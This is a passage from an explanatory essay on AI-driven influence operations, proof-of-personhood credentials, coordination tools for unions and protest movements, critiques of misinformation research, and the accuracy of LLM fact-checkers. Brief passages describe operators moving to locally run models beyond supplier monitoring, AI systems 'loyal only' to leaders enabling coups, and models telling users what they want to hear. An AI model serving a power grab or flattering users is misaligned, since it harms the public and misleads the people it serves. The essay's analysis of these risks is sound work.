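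It is hard to know how much the removals achieved. The posts that stayed online also attracted almost nobody, so the operation might have failed anyway.

Banning an operator from one model may only send it to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that came back and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The Chinese reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, models that people can run on their own computers, where no supplier can monitor them or cut them off. Operators also don't need the most powerful models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, none of which used its most powerful models.

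Reused material can also connect operations. OpenAI once found an account posting images that an earlier Chinese network had shared, but did not consider this enough to prove a link.

OpenAI concluded that stories placed in established media had reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation with a fake think tank and an Iranian one with fake journalists. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 of them. The Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about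 the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. A Polish news report about one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another possible front organisation, a self-styled expert institute based in Israel that accounts in Russia were promoting. Software that looks for synchronised posting would detect little in such cases, because seven fake authors writing different articles for different editors behave much like seven real ones. An editor who insisted on a video call might have been more likely to expose them.

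### Proving that a speaker is a person

Schroeder and colleagues therefore want stronger provenance, meaning evidence of where a message or an account comes from. Content credentials already provide this for files. They are signed records of the camera or software that produced an image and of later edits. A credential that survived copying might have helped to identify the Glasgow video, but it could not have shown whether the thousand accounts sharing the video belonged to different people.

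Detectors for deepfakes and AI-written text have the same limitation, because a union member may use ChatGPT to tidy up a sincere post and a paid troll may write without AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could usually tell their simulated posts from real ones by style, but they had plenty of examples from the model they were trying to recognise. They consider general detectors of AI text unreliable on short posts in several languages.

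Evidence about accounts is more useful here. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, make accounts harder to steal but do not prove that the owner is human. Proof of personhood is meant to show that without revealing who the person is. In one possible design, an organisation checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then issues a digital credential. When the person joins a platform, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that platform. A second account would produce the same code, so the platform could refuse it. Other platforms would receive different codes, so they could not combine their records to track the person.

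This would directly hinder synthetic consensus, since an operator who wanted a thousand accounts would need a thousand people's credentials. People could still sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI post for them, and thieves could take over verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic re-verification and a token subscription fee, which would discourage some operators. But at a dollar a month each, a thousand accounts would cost $1,000 a month, which a government could easily pay.

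The heavier burden of verification might fall on genuine users. Millions of people have no official identification, and checking faces or irises creates sensitive records. Dissidents and whistleblowers need to know that the organisation issuing their credentials cannot reveal their identities, so Schroeder and colleagues favour verified but anonymous accounts and oppose relying on real-name rules.

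Anonymity also limits what a reader can learn from the proof. It could show the tenant that forty commenters are forty different people, but not that any of them lives in her building, which she could find out by knocking on doors.

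## The case for helping people organise and bargain

Suppose a tenant knocks on doors and learns that her neighbours all object to a rent increase. She still risks eviction if she alone refuses to pay it. Advocates of coordination tools think knowing the truth is of limited use to people who cannot safely act on it.

The most detailed proposals are in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle the arrival of very advanced AI, thinks these tools could raise productivity, help nations avoid wars and let AI developers agree to be cautious, as well as help resist propaganda. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, and Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation want similar tools for movements that oppose authoritarian governments. The same reasoning applies to unions, whose members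 also take a risk when they act before their colleagues do.

### Why nobody signs

In a hypothetical workplace of 100 workers, 70 would publicly sign a petition for a union if at least 40 others did, because the employer could hardly punish so many people at once. The other 30 would never sign. But each of the 70 believes that only 20 colleagues would sign, which is too few, so nobody does. The blank petition then seems to confirm that support is low.

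Telling the workers the true figure would help, but might not be enough. Each would still have to go first or trust that 40 others were about to sign.

A sealed pledge removes this risk. Workers sign in private, and whoever holds the list reveals the names only once 41 people have signed. If the list stops at 15 names, they stay secret and the signers lose nothing, so a worker can sign even if she expects the pledge to fail. Once the names are revealed, each signer has the 40 co-signers she wanted, and the remaining 29 supporters can safely add their names in public.

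*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out the general theory. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. For example, Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because they have more to lose.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom would riot alone. Another would join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead needed to see two rioters before joining, the first would still break a window, but nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical, yet an observer would probably describe one as a mob and the other as law-abiding citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

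Granovetter expressed this process as an equation. Let r(t) be the share of people taking part at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when r = F(r). In the workplace, F(x) is zero when x is below 40% and 70% when x is 40% or more. The process can therefore stop at zero or at 70%, with exactly the same workers holding the same views. The sealed pledge moves them from the first outcome to the second. A pledge that let people name their own thresholds would also work in Granovetter's second crowd, where all 100 could act together because even the most cautious person would have 99 companions.

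Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why people may badly misjudge how many others agree with them. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. People who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look weaker still. In September 1977 the CIA judged in a study that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, sixteen months before he went into exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately doubted that it would succeed.

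In Kuran's model, people weigh the social rewards of joining a side, which grow with its expected size, against the discomfort of pretending to hold a view they don't. Suppose both count equally and increase linearly. Let x be a worker's private support for a union, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of colleagues she expects to support it openly. She will speak up for the union if x + S exceeds 1. If she expects 30% to support it openly, her own support must exceed 0.7. If fake accounts convince her that only 10% will, her support must exceed 0.9. The propaganda could therefore silence her without changing her opinion of the union.

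But people who stay silent are not always hiding discontent. A sealed pledge might attract only twelve signatures because most workers are content or distrust the union. Kuran's theory also implies that hidden opposition is hard to measure in advance, which is why he thinks revolutions look inevitable only afterwards.

### What a trusted count repairs

Suppose 30 workers comment on the petition in an online staff forum, and half of them support it. An operator then adds 200 comments from invented colleagues who oppose it. Support among the comments falls from 50% to about 7%. A trusted count would undo this damage by showing how many real colleagues are willing to sign.

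The count also has to exclude fake supporters. If the employer could add 30 invented names to the sealed pledge, the list would open after only 11 real workers had signed, exposing all 11. Whoever runs the pledge must check that each signer works there and has signed only once, while keeping the names from the employer. A leak at 25 signatures would be especially harmful because it would identify the most committed supporters before enough others had signed to keep them safe.

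None of this requires AI. A lawyer trusted by the workers could check signatures against a staff list and keep the pledge locked away. Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a promise that takes effect only if enough others join. Forethought also mentions dominant assurance contracts, in which the organiser pays the signers if too few people join. If the organiser promised each signer $10 in that case, even a worker who expected the pledge to fail would have a reason to sign. AI could help more with related tasks, such as finding potential signers, deciding what to demand and checking whether the employer keeps its promises.

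### Why movements might need AI

Chenoweth's research suggests that organised groups are losing more often. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, a talk at Columbia University, Chenoweth (2025) compared campaigns from the past 125 years that aimed to overthrow governments or gain independence. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, but their success rate has fallen especially fast in the last ten years. Campaigns for more limited reforms, including wage and labour campaigns, still achieve all their demands about as often as before, but they suffer more outright defeats and win fewer partial concessions.

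Armed campaigns are also failing more often, so Chenoweth doubts that peaceful protest itself is at fault and thinks governments have learned to defeat mass movements. Autocrats need police officers, officials and business owners to cooperate, and successful movements persuade enough of these people to stop. In Serbia in 2000, police ordered to fire on unarmed demonstrators pretended not to hear. Activists heard the order on stolen walkie-talkies, saw that nobody obeyed and realised they had won.

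Governments now work harder to control what people learn about each other. After the coup in Myanmar, the regime shut down the internet to stop people organising on Facebook. When it had done something terrible to an activist, it restored access so that the news would frighten people, then cut it off again. This let people learn how dangerous resistance was without finding out how many others were still willing to resist.

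Chenoweth argues that movements should not leave AI to governments and technology companies. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports that most participants at a workshop of organisers, technologists and social scientists agreed. They thought that rejecting AI entirely would leave movements further behind, but that people should remain responsible for strategy and judgement.

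In the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), Gladstein goes further and expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help dissidents much more than they help dictators. His reason is that dictators already employ investigators, designers and public relations firms, while most dissident groups have none of these. At one hackathon sponsored by the foundation, eight dissidents and a group of developers built working tools in 28 hours.

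This is a good argument about office work, but it is weaker for surveillance. Even a rich government could not employ enough people to read every citizen's messages, and AI may remove that limit.

Gladstein takes the danger seriously. His foundation's system lets activists choose between a leading commercial model, whose supplier can read their messages, and a model that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the company operating the computer cannot look inside. He also wants organisations to build an "organizational brain", an AI system that reads staff messages and meeting transcripts and can quickly draft a report to donors. The system would save a small group many hours, but police who seized a manager's unlocked phone might query it about everything the group had done.

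### From finding allies to enforcing a deal

People who want to organise must first find allies. Forethought imagines AI assistants that, with users' permission, read their posts, emails and chatbot histories to learn what they want, and then search for others with compatible aims. Each assistant would reveal only enough for both people to decide whether to make contact. Forethought thinks current AI could already support a basic version, but admits that it does not know how best to protect users' privacy without also helping criminals find partners in secret.

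A database of workers who might want a union would become a blacklist if their employer obtained it. The employer could also create a fake sympathiser and wait for the software to introduce real ones. Chenoweth's 2025 report *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* says some participants in an earlier workshop hoped AI could identify infiltrators before they did any harm. But if the AI wrongly identified someone as an infiltrator, the accusation could divide the group as much as a real infiltrator could.

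Once people have found each other, they have to decide what they want. Forethought proposes a system that would privately interview 3 to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and suggest a joint position. Participants would approve the position or object to it, and the system would revise it in response to objections. Forethought considers this fairly feasible because LLMs are good at gathering and summarising views, and it notes that participants found an early version, the 2024 Habermas Machine, useful. It is less sure that current models can accurately map an ongoing discussion. Developers need to show that the system works better than ordinary methods, and to stop participants from manipulating it with lies or hidden instructions.

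Private interviews could be particularly useful to a union whose members hide their views at meetings, as Kuran's theory predicts. A member who is afraid to tell her supervisor's friends that she would strike might tell an interviewer, if she trusted it to keep her answer private. But Chenoweth's workshop report warns that relying too heavily on AI could bypass the messy discussions that give movements their energy. Members may be more willing to strike for a demand they have argued over in person than for one they first saw in an AI summary.

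A union also needs to understand its current contract and the employer's finances. According to Forethought, LLMs can already extract the main terms of an agreement at a basic level and compare an institution's public claims with its internal records fairly reliably. It proposes these comparisons for public oversight bodies, but a union could similarly check whether a company that says it is short of money in negotiations has told investors that profits are rising. Forethought thinks today's systems may still raise too many false alarms when they search very large collections of documents. They also handle falsified records poorly, and an employer may refuse to provide its records at all.

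The union then has to turn members' priorities into proposals and work out what they would cost. Suppose the 100 workers earn an average of $40,000 a year, for a total payroll of $4 million. A pay rise of 0.4% would cost the employer $16,000 a year, or $160 per worker. One extra day of paid leave would cost about $15,400, assuming 260 paid days a year and no need for replacement staff. If most workers would rather have the day off than the $160, the union can offer a swap that benefits both sides. A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but an AI system could draw on the interviews to suggest which of many possible swaps members might like.

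Forethought believes developers could use existing LLMs to build an app that helps people prepare their negotiating position. But LLMs may give users the answers they want to hear, and Forethought has not found a way to ensure that such systems serve users' real interests. A union that relied on AI advice that overstated the strength of its position might reject a good offer. Chenoweth suggests using AI to test a plan by predicting how opponents would respond, but cautions that the AI's advice would be based largely on past campaigns, whose methods may no longer work.

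Forethought's more ambitious proposal is for AI delegates to do the negotiating. Each side's delegate would learn its priorities and ask for guidance on important choices, while a neutral AI mediator would hear confidential information from both and look for a deal. Suppose a union would accept a 3% pay rise and the employer would pay up to 5%. If both tell the mediator the truth and it chooses the midpoint, they agree on 4%. But if the union says it needs 4.5%, the midpoint rises to 4.75%. If the employer also lies and says it can pay only 3.5%, the mediator finds no deal, even though one exists.

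Forethought accepts that no mediator can remove every incentive to lie without giving up many good deals, and hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile. It thinks people can already try AI delegates in low-stakes negotiations, such as choosing an office temperature, but that important negotiations need better security than is currently possible. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) describes a broader gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. Agents have improved quickly since then, but an occasional mistake matters more in a contract that binds workers for years than in a draft that somebody can correct.

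After the two sides reach a deal, somebody has to check that they keep it. Forethought imagines an AI auditor that could examine an employer's confidential payroll, report to the union whether everyone had received the agreed overtime rate, and then delete the data. It considers this the most technically difficult of its main proposals, because both sides would need to be very confident that the auditor had received genuine and complete records and would not leak them. A simpler tool could compare the contract with payslips that members chose to share, though it would miss violations affecting everyone else.

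Forethought suggests that if the audit led to a dispute, an AI arbitrator could collect evidence, hear both sides and explain its decision, with the option of appealing to a person. Current models can do basic versions of these steps, but Forethought doubts their judgement in high-stakes cases and their ability to resolve conflicting digital evidence about real events. No one can yet prove that such a system is neutral, and workers would reasonably want that proof if their employer had chosen it.

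Activists have already used AI to check whether officials were following rules. In 2018 a Russian group used an algorithm to search footage from polling-station cameras for unusual movements near ballot boxes. Chenoweth says the group found hundreds of apparent cases of ballot stuffing. According to a participant in the 2024 workshop, the government then stopped releasing to the public the election footage that this method relies on.

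### The same tools for cartels and coups

Forethought warns that companies could use coordination tools to fix prices, and that criminals or coup plotters could use them to organise in secret. The sealed pledge would suit a cartel well, because five suppliers could each promise to raise their prices if the other four did, and learn each other's decisions only once all five had agreed. The software would work the same way as it would for a union petition, although the law in many countries treats the two very differently.

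Small groups with clear shared interests already cooperate more easily than large ones. Easier coordination could therefore help 5,000 workers more than five executives, who can already meet over dinner. But Forethought worries that tools that need a lot of computing power will help wealthy users first. It also expects tools that keep information confidential to be the easiest to abuse.

Forethought proposes developing the safer tools first. It expects people to build coordination technology anyway, because it will be so useful, and thinks careful developers can influence which versions spread. It sees little potential for misuse in group discussions that everyone involved can inspect. It is also optimistic about software that finds weaknesses in an organisation's rules, provided that everyone has access to it and can fix those weaknesses before someone exploits them. Better coordination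 could also help the public resist cartels and coups. Forethought is still unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and its proposal depends on developers choosing safer designs even when secretive ones are more profitable.

Movements could also misuse these tools for the kind of deception the tools are supposed to counter. Chenoweth and colleagues ask whether activists should send legislators large numbers of AI-written messages that appear to come from constituents. If activists do this, legislators will have more reason to dismiss genuine letters, and honest campaigns will find it harder to prove they have support.

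Coordination may also become less powerful as AI improves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that military and government leaders could eventually replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need human supporters to seize power. Machines built to obey would carry out an order to shoot that Serbia's police could ignore. Unions face a similar problem, because a strike costs an employer less if AI can do the strikers' work.

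## The case that such tools miss the causes

Critics of these tools doubt that people's main problem is a lack of corrections, warnings about fake accounts or accurate headcounts. Some misinformation researchers argue that few people see much false content online, and that those who do usually went looking for it. Labour organisers and scholars think workers stay unorganised because they are afraid, divided or facing an employer whom the law favours, and that better information changes little of this.

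### How few people see most of the falsehoods

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, argues that public debate relies on large numbers without giving the totals needed to put them in proportion. Russian posts may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Around the same election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. When television is included, fake news sites accounted for only 0.1% of Americans' media diet. Yet Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

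Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees. On Twitter around the 2016 election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Between 2016 and 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content.

Suppose 100,000 people see false posts a million times in total in a month, and exposure is as concentrated as on Twitter. The 1,000 most exposed people would see about 800 each, and the other 99,000 would see about two each. A correction tool that persuaded everyone except those 1,000 people would still miss four-fifths of the exposures.

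### Demand, politicians and television

Budak and colleagues think the heaviest users see so much false and extreme content mainly because they want it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Its users moved to similar sites, and overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. On YouTube, 41% of views of far-right videos came through links on other sites, while only 0.4% of the platform's recommendations led to extremist channels. David Rothschild, a co-author of the review, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who arrive for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

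In their review, Budak and colleagues also question how much blame platforms' ranking systems deserve. In one large experiment, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the usual feed, but their political attitudes were no different after three months. Budak and colleagues still want to hold platforms responsible for features that let makers of extreme content gain subscribers and earn money from them.

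Most people are likely to encounter false claims through politicians or news programmes. Television still dominates news consumption, and politicians work hard to influence what it covers. Budak and colleagues note that politicians and mainstream media amplified false claims about COVID-19 and about voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A fact-checker can ask for a correction, but a politician who benefits from the claim has little reason to withdraw it.

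If demand limits how many false stories people consume, making them cheaper to produce should matter little, because people who want them already have plenty. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this reasoning to generative AI and called fears about it overblown. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they also doubted that personalised falsehoods would persuade many people, since most recipients pay no attention to such messages. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects others had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

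AI-made advertising in the 2026 American midterms complicates this conclusion, because campaigns spent far more on it than in 2024 and advertisements reach people who did not seek them out. But most of the sponsors were politicians and their allies, whom Budak and colleagues consider more important than anonymous accounts.

### What the exposure figures may leave out

A small average effect can still decide a close election. Eady and colleagues' study of Russian posts estimated a slight fall in Donald Trump's vote, but its margin of error included a rise of up to 0.78 percentage points. He won Michigan by about 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by about 0.7, so the study cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter in those states. By the same reasoning, a correction that changed very few minds could still be worth having.

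Even if exposure to false content is concentrated in a small group, a few hundred people who act on a false story can do serious damage. Budak and colleagues cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and for this reason they want researchers and platforms to pay more attention to the heaviest users. Those users may be the least willing to ask a chatbot whether they are mistaken.

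Most of the studies in the review also measure the wrong thing for judging AI swarms. They classify whole websites or channels as untrustworthy and count how often people visit them. If a fake neighbour joined a local parents' group and called a rent increase fair without linking to such a website, these studies would record no exposure. The extremism researcher Berger (2024) noted that the review addresses "three very specific claims", which concern average exposure, the role of algorithms, and social media as a cause of wider problems such as polarisation. None of them concerns whether fake accounts can mislead people about what their neighbours think.

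The exposure figures are also old, covering roughly 2016 to 2021, and most come from rich democracies. They predate operators' ability to use LLMs to run convincing accounts in communities that had shown no interest in propaganda. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false content. Of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent working on false or misleading content in 2020, only 13% went to content outside the United States. Researchers disagree even about the countries they have studied most. Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among them and cited another commentary in *Nature* arguing that online misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

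Better data could settle part of this dispute. Budak and colleagues ask platforms to reveal what people see, which can be quite different from what they share, and to run experiments with outside researchers. Suppose a platform found a swarm and hid its posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise have seen them. If the two halves later differed in how they voted, or in how many neighbours they thought supported a policy, sceptics would have good reason to change their minds. If several such experiments found no difference, defenders would have to explain why swarms deserve so much attention. But *Misinformed about misinformation*, a response to the polarised debate, warns that platforms are sharing less data with researchers, particularly in the Global South, where evidence is most limited.

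### What a structure test measures

Jane McAlevey, an American union organiser and scholar who died in 2024, distinguished mobilising from organising. Mobilisers turn out people who already agree with them, while organisers spend their time on people who are undecided or hostile. In Current Affairs' *Jane McAlevey on How To Organize for Power* (2019), she imagined an organisation with 100,000 supporters that uses better social media to raise attendance at its protests from 300 to 4,000. It would still have turned out only 4% of its supporters and won over nobody new.

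Union organisers check their progress with structure tests, in which they ask everyone in a defined group to do something that carries a risk. McAlevey gave the example of a hospital with 1,000 nurses. Organisers first find out whom the nurses on each unit and shift turn to for advice. These people may dislike the union, and winning them over is the organisers' main job. Once won over, they carry a short petition to their colleagues, who sign it by hand, knowing that their manager will see it. McAlevey wanted 950 signatures. The first petition might take seven weeks, and the nurses would repeat the process until they could do it in three days. After each attempt, they would use a wall chart to see who had not signed and plan how to approach each of them.

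Later tests require more commitment. Rutgers SMLR's *How Jane McAlevey Transformed the Labor Movement* describes a progression from attending a meeting to wearing buttons at work to joining a walkout. Teachers in Los Angeles held eight structure tests over three years before their 2019 strike. McAlevey wanted at least 90% of workers to take part in a strike vote and at least 90% of those to vote yes, so that at least 81% of the whole workforce supported the strike. A 98% yes vote on a 35% turnout sounds stronger but represents only 34% of the workforce.

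A large online following is weak evidence that a strike would force a hospital to close its wards, because people can follow a page without effort or any contact with colleagues who disagree. Suppose a page supporting the nurses has 5,000 followers, but only 400 of them work at the hospital and only 250 of those would sign a petition that their manager will read. The union has 25% of the nurses, perhaps nearly all on the day shift.

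The sealed pledge has a similar weakness, because it does not prepare workers for how their employer responds once they come forward. It also takes people's willingness to act as given, whereas McAlevey would have spent much of her time on the most respected of the 30 workers who would never sign. Her petition also provides the trusted count that advocates of coordination tools want, because nurses sign it in front of their colleagues. That makes a signer harder to fake than a commenter in a staff forum, where an operator can invent 200 of them.

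### The defeat at Bessemer

In 2021, workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, rejected a union by 1,798 votes to 738. In *Blowout in Bessemer*, McAlevey blamed the campaign's approach more than any other factor. The union had thought about 1,500 people worked there, but Amazon said there were 5,800. A union needs signed cards from 30% of the workforce to get an election, so the number required rose from 450 to 1,740.

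McAlevey told Democracy Now! that Amazon had probably inflated its figure, but that the organisers should then have found out whether a majority would publicly promise to vote yes. She had been trained to seek an election only with cards from at least 75% of workers, because she expected the employer's campaign to take away a quarter of the union's support. A union that began with 75 of 100 workers would keep about 56 and win, while one that began with 60 would keep 45 and lose. She also wanted organisers to visit every worker at home, since people would be too frightened to talk at the warehouse gate. The Nation's *How to Lose a Union Drive* quotes her view that "social media and shortcut digital approaches don't work" against an employer who relies on fear and division.

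Others thought this was unfair to the organisers. New Labor Forum's *Crushing Unions, by Any Means Necessary* attributes the defeat to Amazon's power and its readiness to do whatever it took to win, even if it probably broke the law. One election cannot settle the argument, because the union had a poor list and faced an exceptionally determined employer. McAlevey also thought Amazon had broken the law, and claimed only that her methods improved a union's chances.

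Her model has critics on the left too. House and Gray (2026) largely defend it in *Passing the structure test*, but they report complaints that it is expensive and depends heavily on paid staff. Some critics also think unions that wait for a supermajority miss moments when a committed minority could win, and that officials who oppose a strike can use the threshold as an excuse.

### Winning a vote without winning a contract

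American law does not require an employer and a new union to reach an agreement. *Workers are winning union elections, but it can take years*, a 2023 fact sheet from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour laws, collects several studies of what happens after a union wins an election. *The Faster Labor Contracts Act, Explained* (UCLA Institute for Research on Labor and Employment, 2026) adds a recent figure for California.

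| Union elections studied | No contract after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003, random national sample | 52% | 37% | 30% |
| 1999–2004, more than 8,000 union wins | 44% | – | – |
| 2018, 226 elections | 63% | 43% | – |
| 2024, California | 50% | – | – |

The studies used different samples, so the table cannot show whether delays are getting worse. Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026) puts the average time to a first contract at 463 days, excluding unions that never got one.

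Negotiating slowly can help an employer a good deal when turnover is high, because union supporters leave. Suppose 60 of 100 workers vote for a union and half of the staff leave each year. After 463 days, only about 25 of the 60 still work there. Their replacements took no part in the campaign and may feel little loyalty to the union. After a year, the employer can also challenge the union's right to represent the workers.

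Starbucks workers have organised widely without winning a contract. Baristas in Buffalo, New York, unionised in late 2021, and their union, Starbucks Workers United, has since won elections at nearly 700 locations and gained more than 12,000 members. It began its largest and longest strike in November 2025. According to Jacobin's *Starbucks Workers Are Calling for a Nationwide Boycott* (2026), the company briefly seemed ready to bargain but then, in the union's view, went back to stonewalling. The workers had already found each other, voted and struck together, but they lacked a way to make the company sign a contract.

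The House of Representatives passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act in June by 230 votes to 193, according to NPR's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026). Under the bill, employers would have to start negotiating within ten days of recognising a union. If the two sides had no agreement after 90 days, they would go to mediation, and if that failed, three arbitrators would set a binding first contract. Spencer (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Faster Labor Contracts Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this would take decisions away from workers and employers. The UCLA institute is more sympathetic but accepts that arbitrators might also give workers less than they wanted. In September it thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Senate.

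### Where software could still help organisers

Advocates of coordination tools can accept much of this and reply that software could reduce the time conversations take. Phenomenal World (2025) estimates that raising the unionised share of American workers by one percentage point would mean organising about 1.5 million people, at a cost of about $1.5 billion, or $1,000 each.

Suppose a union wanted to visit all 5,800 workers at Bessemer, and each visit took an hour, including travel. Ten organisers who each spent 25 hours a week on visits and 15 on lists, notes and translation would need about 23 weeks. If software cut the office work to five hours, they could finish in about 17. The gain depends on the union using the saved hours for visits rather than cutting staff or sending more messages to people who already agree.

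The Bessemer campaign also suggests that information matters more than some critics think. McAlevey's first warning sign was that the union misjudged how many people worked in the warehouse. Software that combined job advertisements, shift patterns and workers' own reports might have produced a better estimate before the union asked for an election.

McAlevey had little patience for theories of organising that nobody had used to win a hard election. A union could meet her standard by giving new software to a random half of its campaigns, with the same number of organisers in each half, and comparing hand-signed petitions, election results and contracts signed within two years. More signatures and election wins in the campaigns with the software would answer her doubts about digital shortcuts. Those who blame the law would also want more contracts. If Congress passed the Faster Labor Contracts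 Act and contracts then came sooner even at workplaces without the software, that would support their explanation.

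## Are AI verdicts accurate enough to rely on?

AI verdicts are most reliable when good evidence about a claim is already online and the model finds it, and least reliable on new pictures and breaking news, when people most want a quick answer. The accuracy needed also depends on how the verdicts are used. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot that answers questions could make software that labels every post on a platform almost useless.

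### Looking up a verdict or working it out

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that it had too little information. Some models could reason at length before answering, and some could search the web. In a second round, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles that seemed relevant to the claim.

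The measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines precision (how often the model was right when it chose that rating) with recall (how many of the claims that deserved the rating received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model was almost never wrong when it chose "Pants on Fire" (a precision of 1.00), but it found only 64% of the claims with that rating (a recall of 0.64). Its F1 for that rating was therefore 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / 1.64, or 0.78. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the six ratings, was 0.92. Macro F1 counts every rating equally, so a model that always answered "False", the most common rating, would be right about 31% of the claims but score only 0.08. Random guessing would score about 0.16.

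| Model | On its own | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On their own, most models did only a little better than guessing. Reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's, which rarely cited a page. The summaries raised scores by an average of 233%, partly because the models' initial scores were so low. GPT-4o with web search gained only 21%.

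However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the right summary was among the six the model received. The models mostly had to recognise a claim and copy its rating. That is useful for claim matching, but the results reveal little about how the models would judge a claim that nobody had checked. The web search scores have the same problem, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

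Many other tests make the same mistake. According to *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), the evidence supplied with test claims often comes from the article that gives the ruling. Researchers can try to exclude later pages, but search engines' date filters let some through. Using only new claims does not fully solve the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) looked at fact-checks published in late 2025, after the tested models' training data ended, and found that some of the claims concerned older facts the models could already have learned.

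### What newer models have changed

DeVerna and colleagues tested no model newer than March 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do. In *SciTrue* (2026), a system that combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, reached 96.2% on a set of scientific claims scored in pairs. Its developers think most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. They also found that the order in which the organisers released the claims revealed the answers, and they corrected for this.

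Newer models still depend on the evidence they find. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims. Replacing the documents a system had retrieved with ones chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much more recent model than the others, on 63 claims. The model judged 81.0% correctly with no evidence and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence, but only 38.1% with poorly retrieved evidence.

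Bad evidence therefore hurt performance far more than good evidence helped it. Part of the drop may have been caution, since a model given irrelevant documents has some reason to answer that the evidence is insufficient. But a reader who wanted a verdict would still have been better off if the model had never searched. The table above has a milder example, in which GPT-4o mini did worse with web search and the summaries together than with the summaries alone.

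Systems can also do well on one subject and badly on another. In the tests by Usmanova and colleagues, the system that did best on biomedical claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 on those claims, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

A model can also find the right page and fail to use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines this failure with 225 facts, some from the official labels of American medicines, that changed after 16 February 2026, when the training data of the study's most recent model ended. Answering from memory, GPT-5.6 Luna got only 24 of 103 questions right. The researchers asked models with web search to check either the current fact or the outdated one, and recorded how often they relied on the short extracts in search results without opening a page. A fact-checker who did that would miss any correction further down the page.

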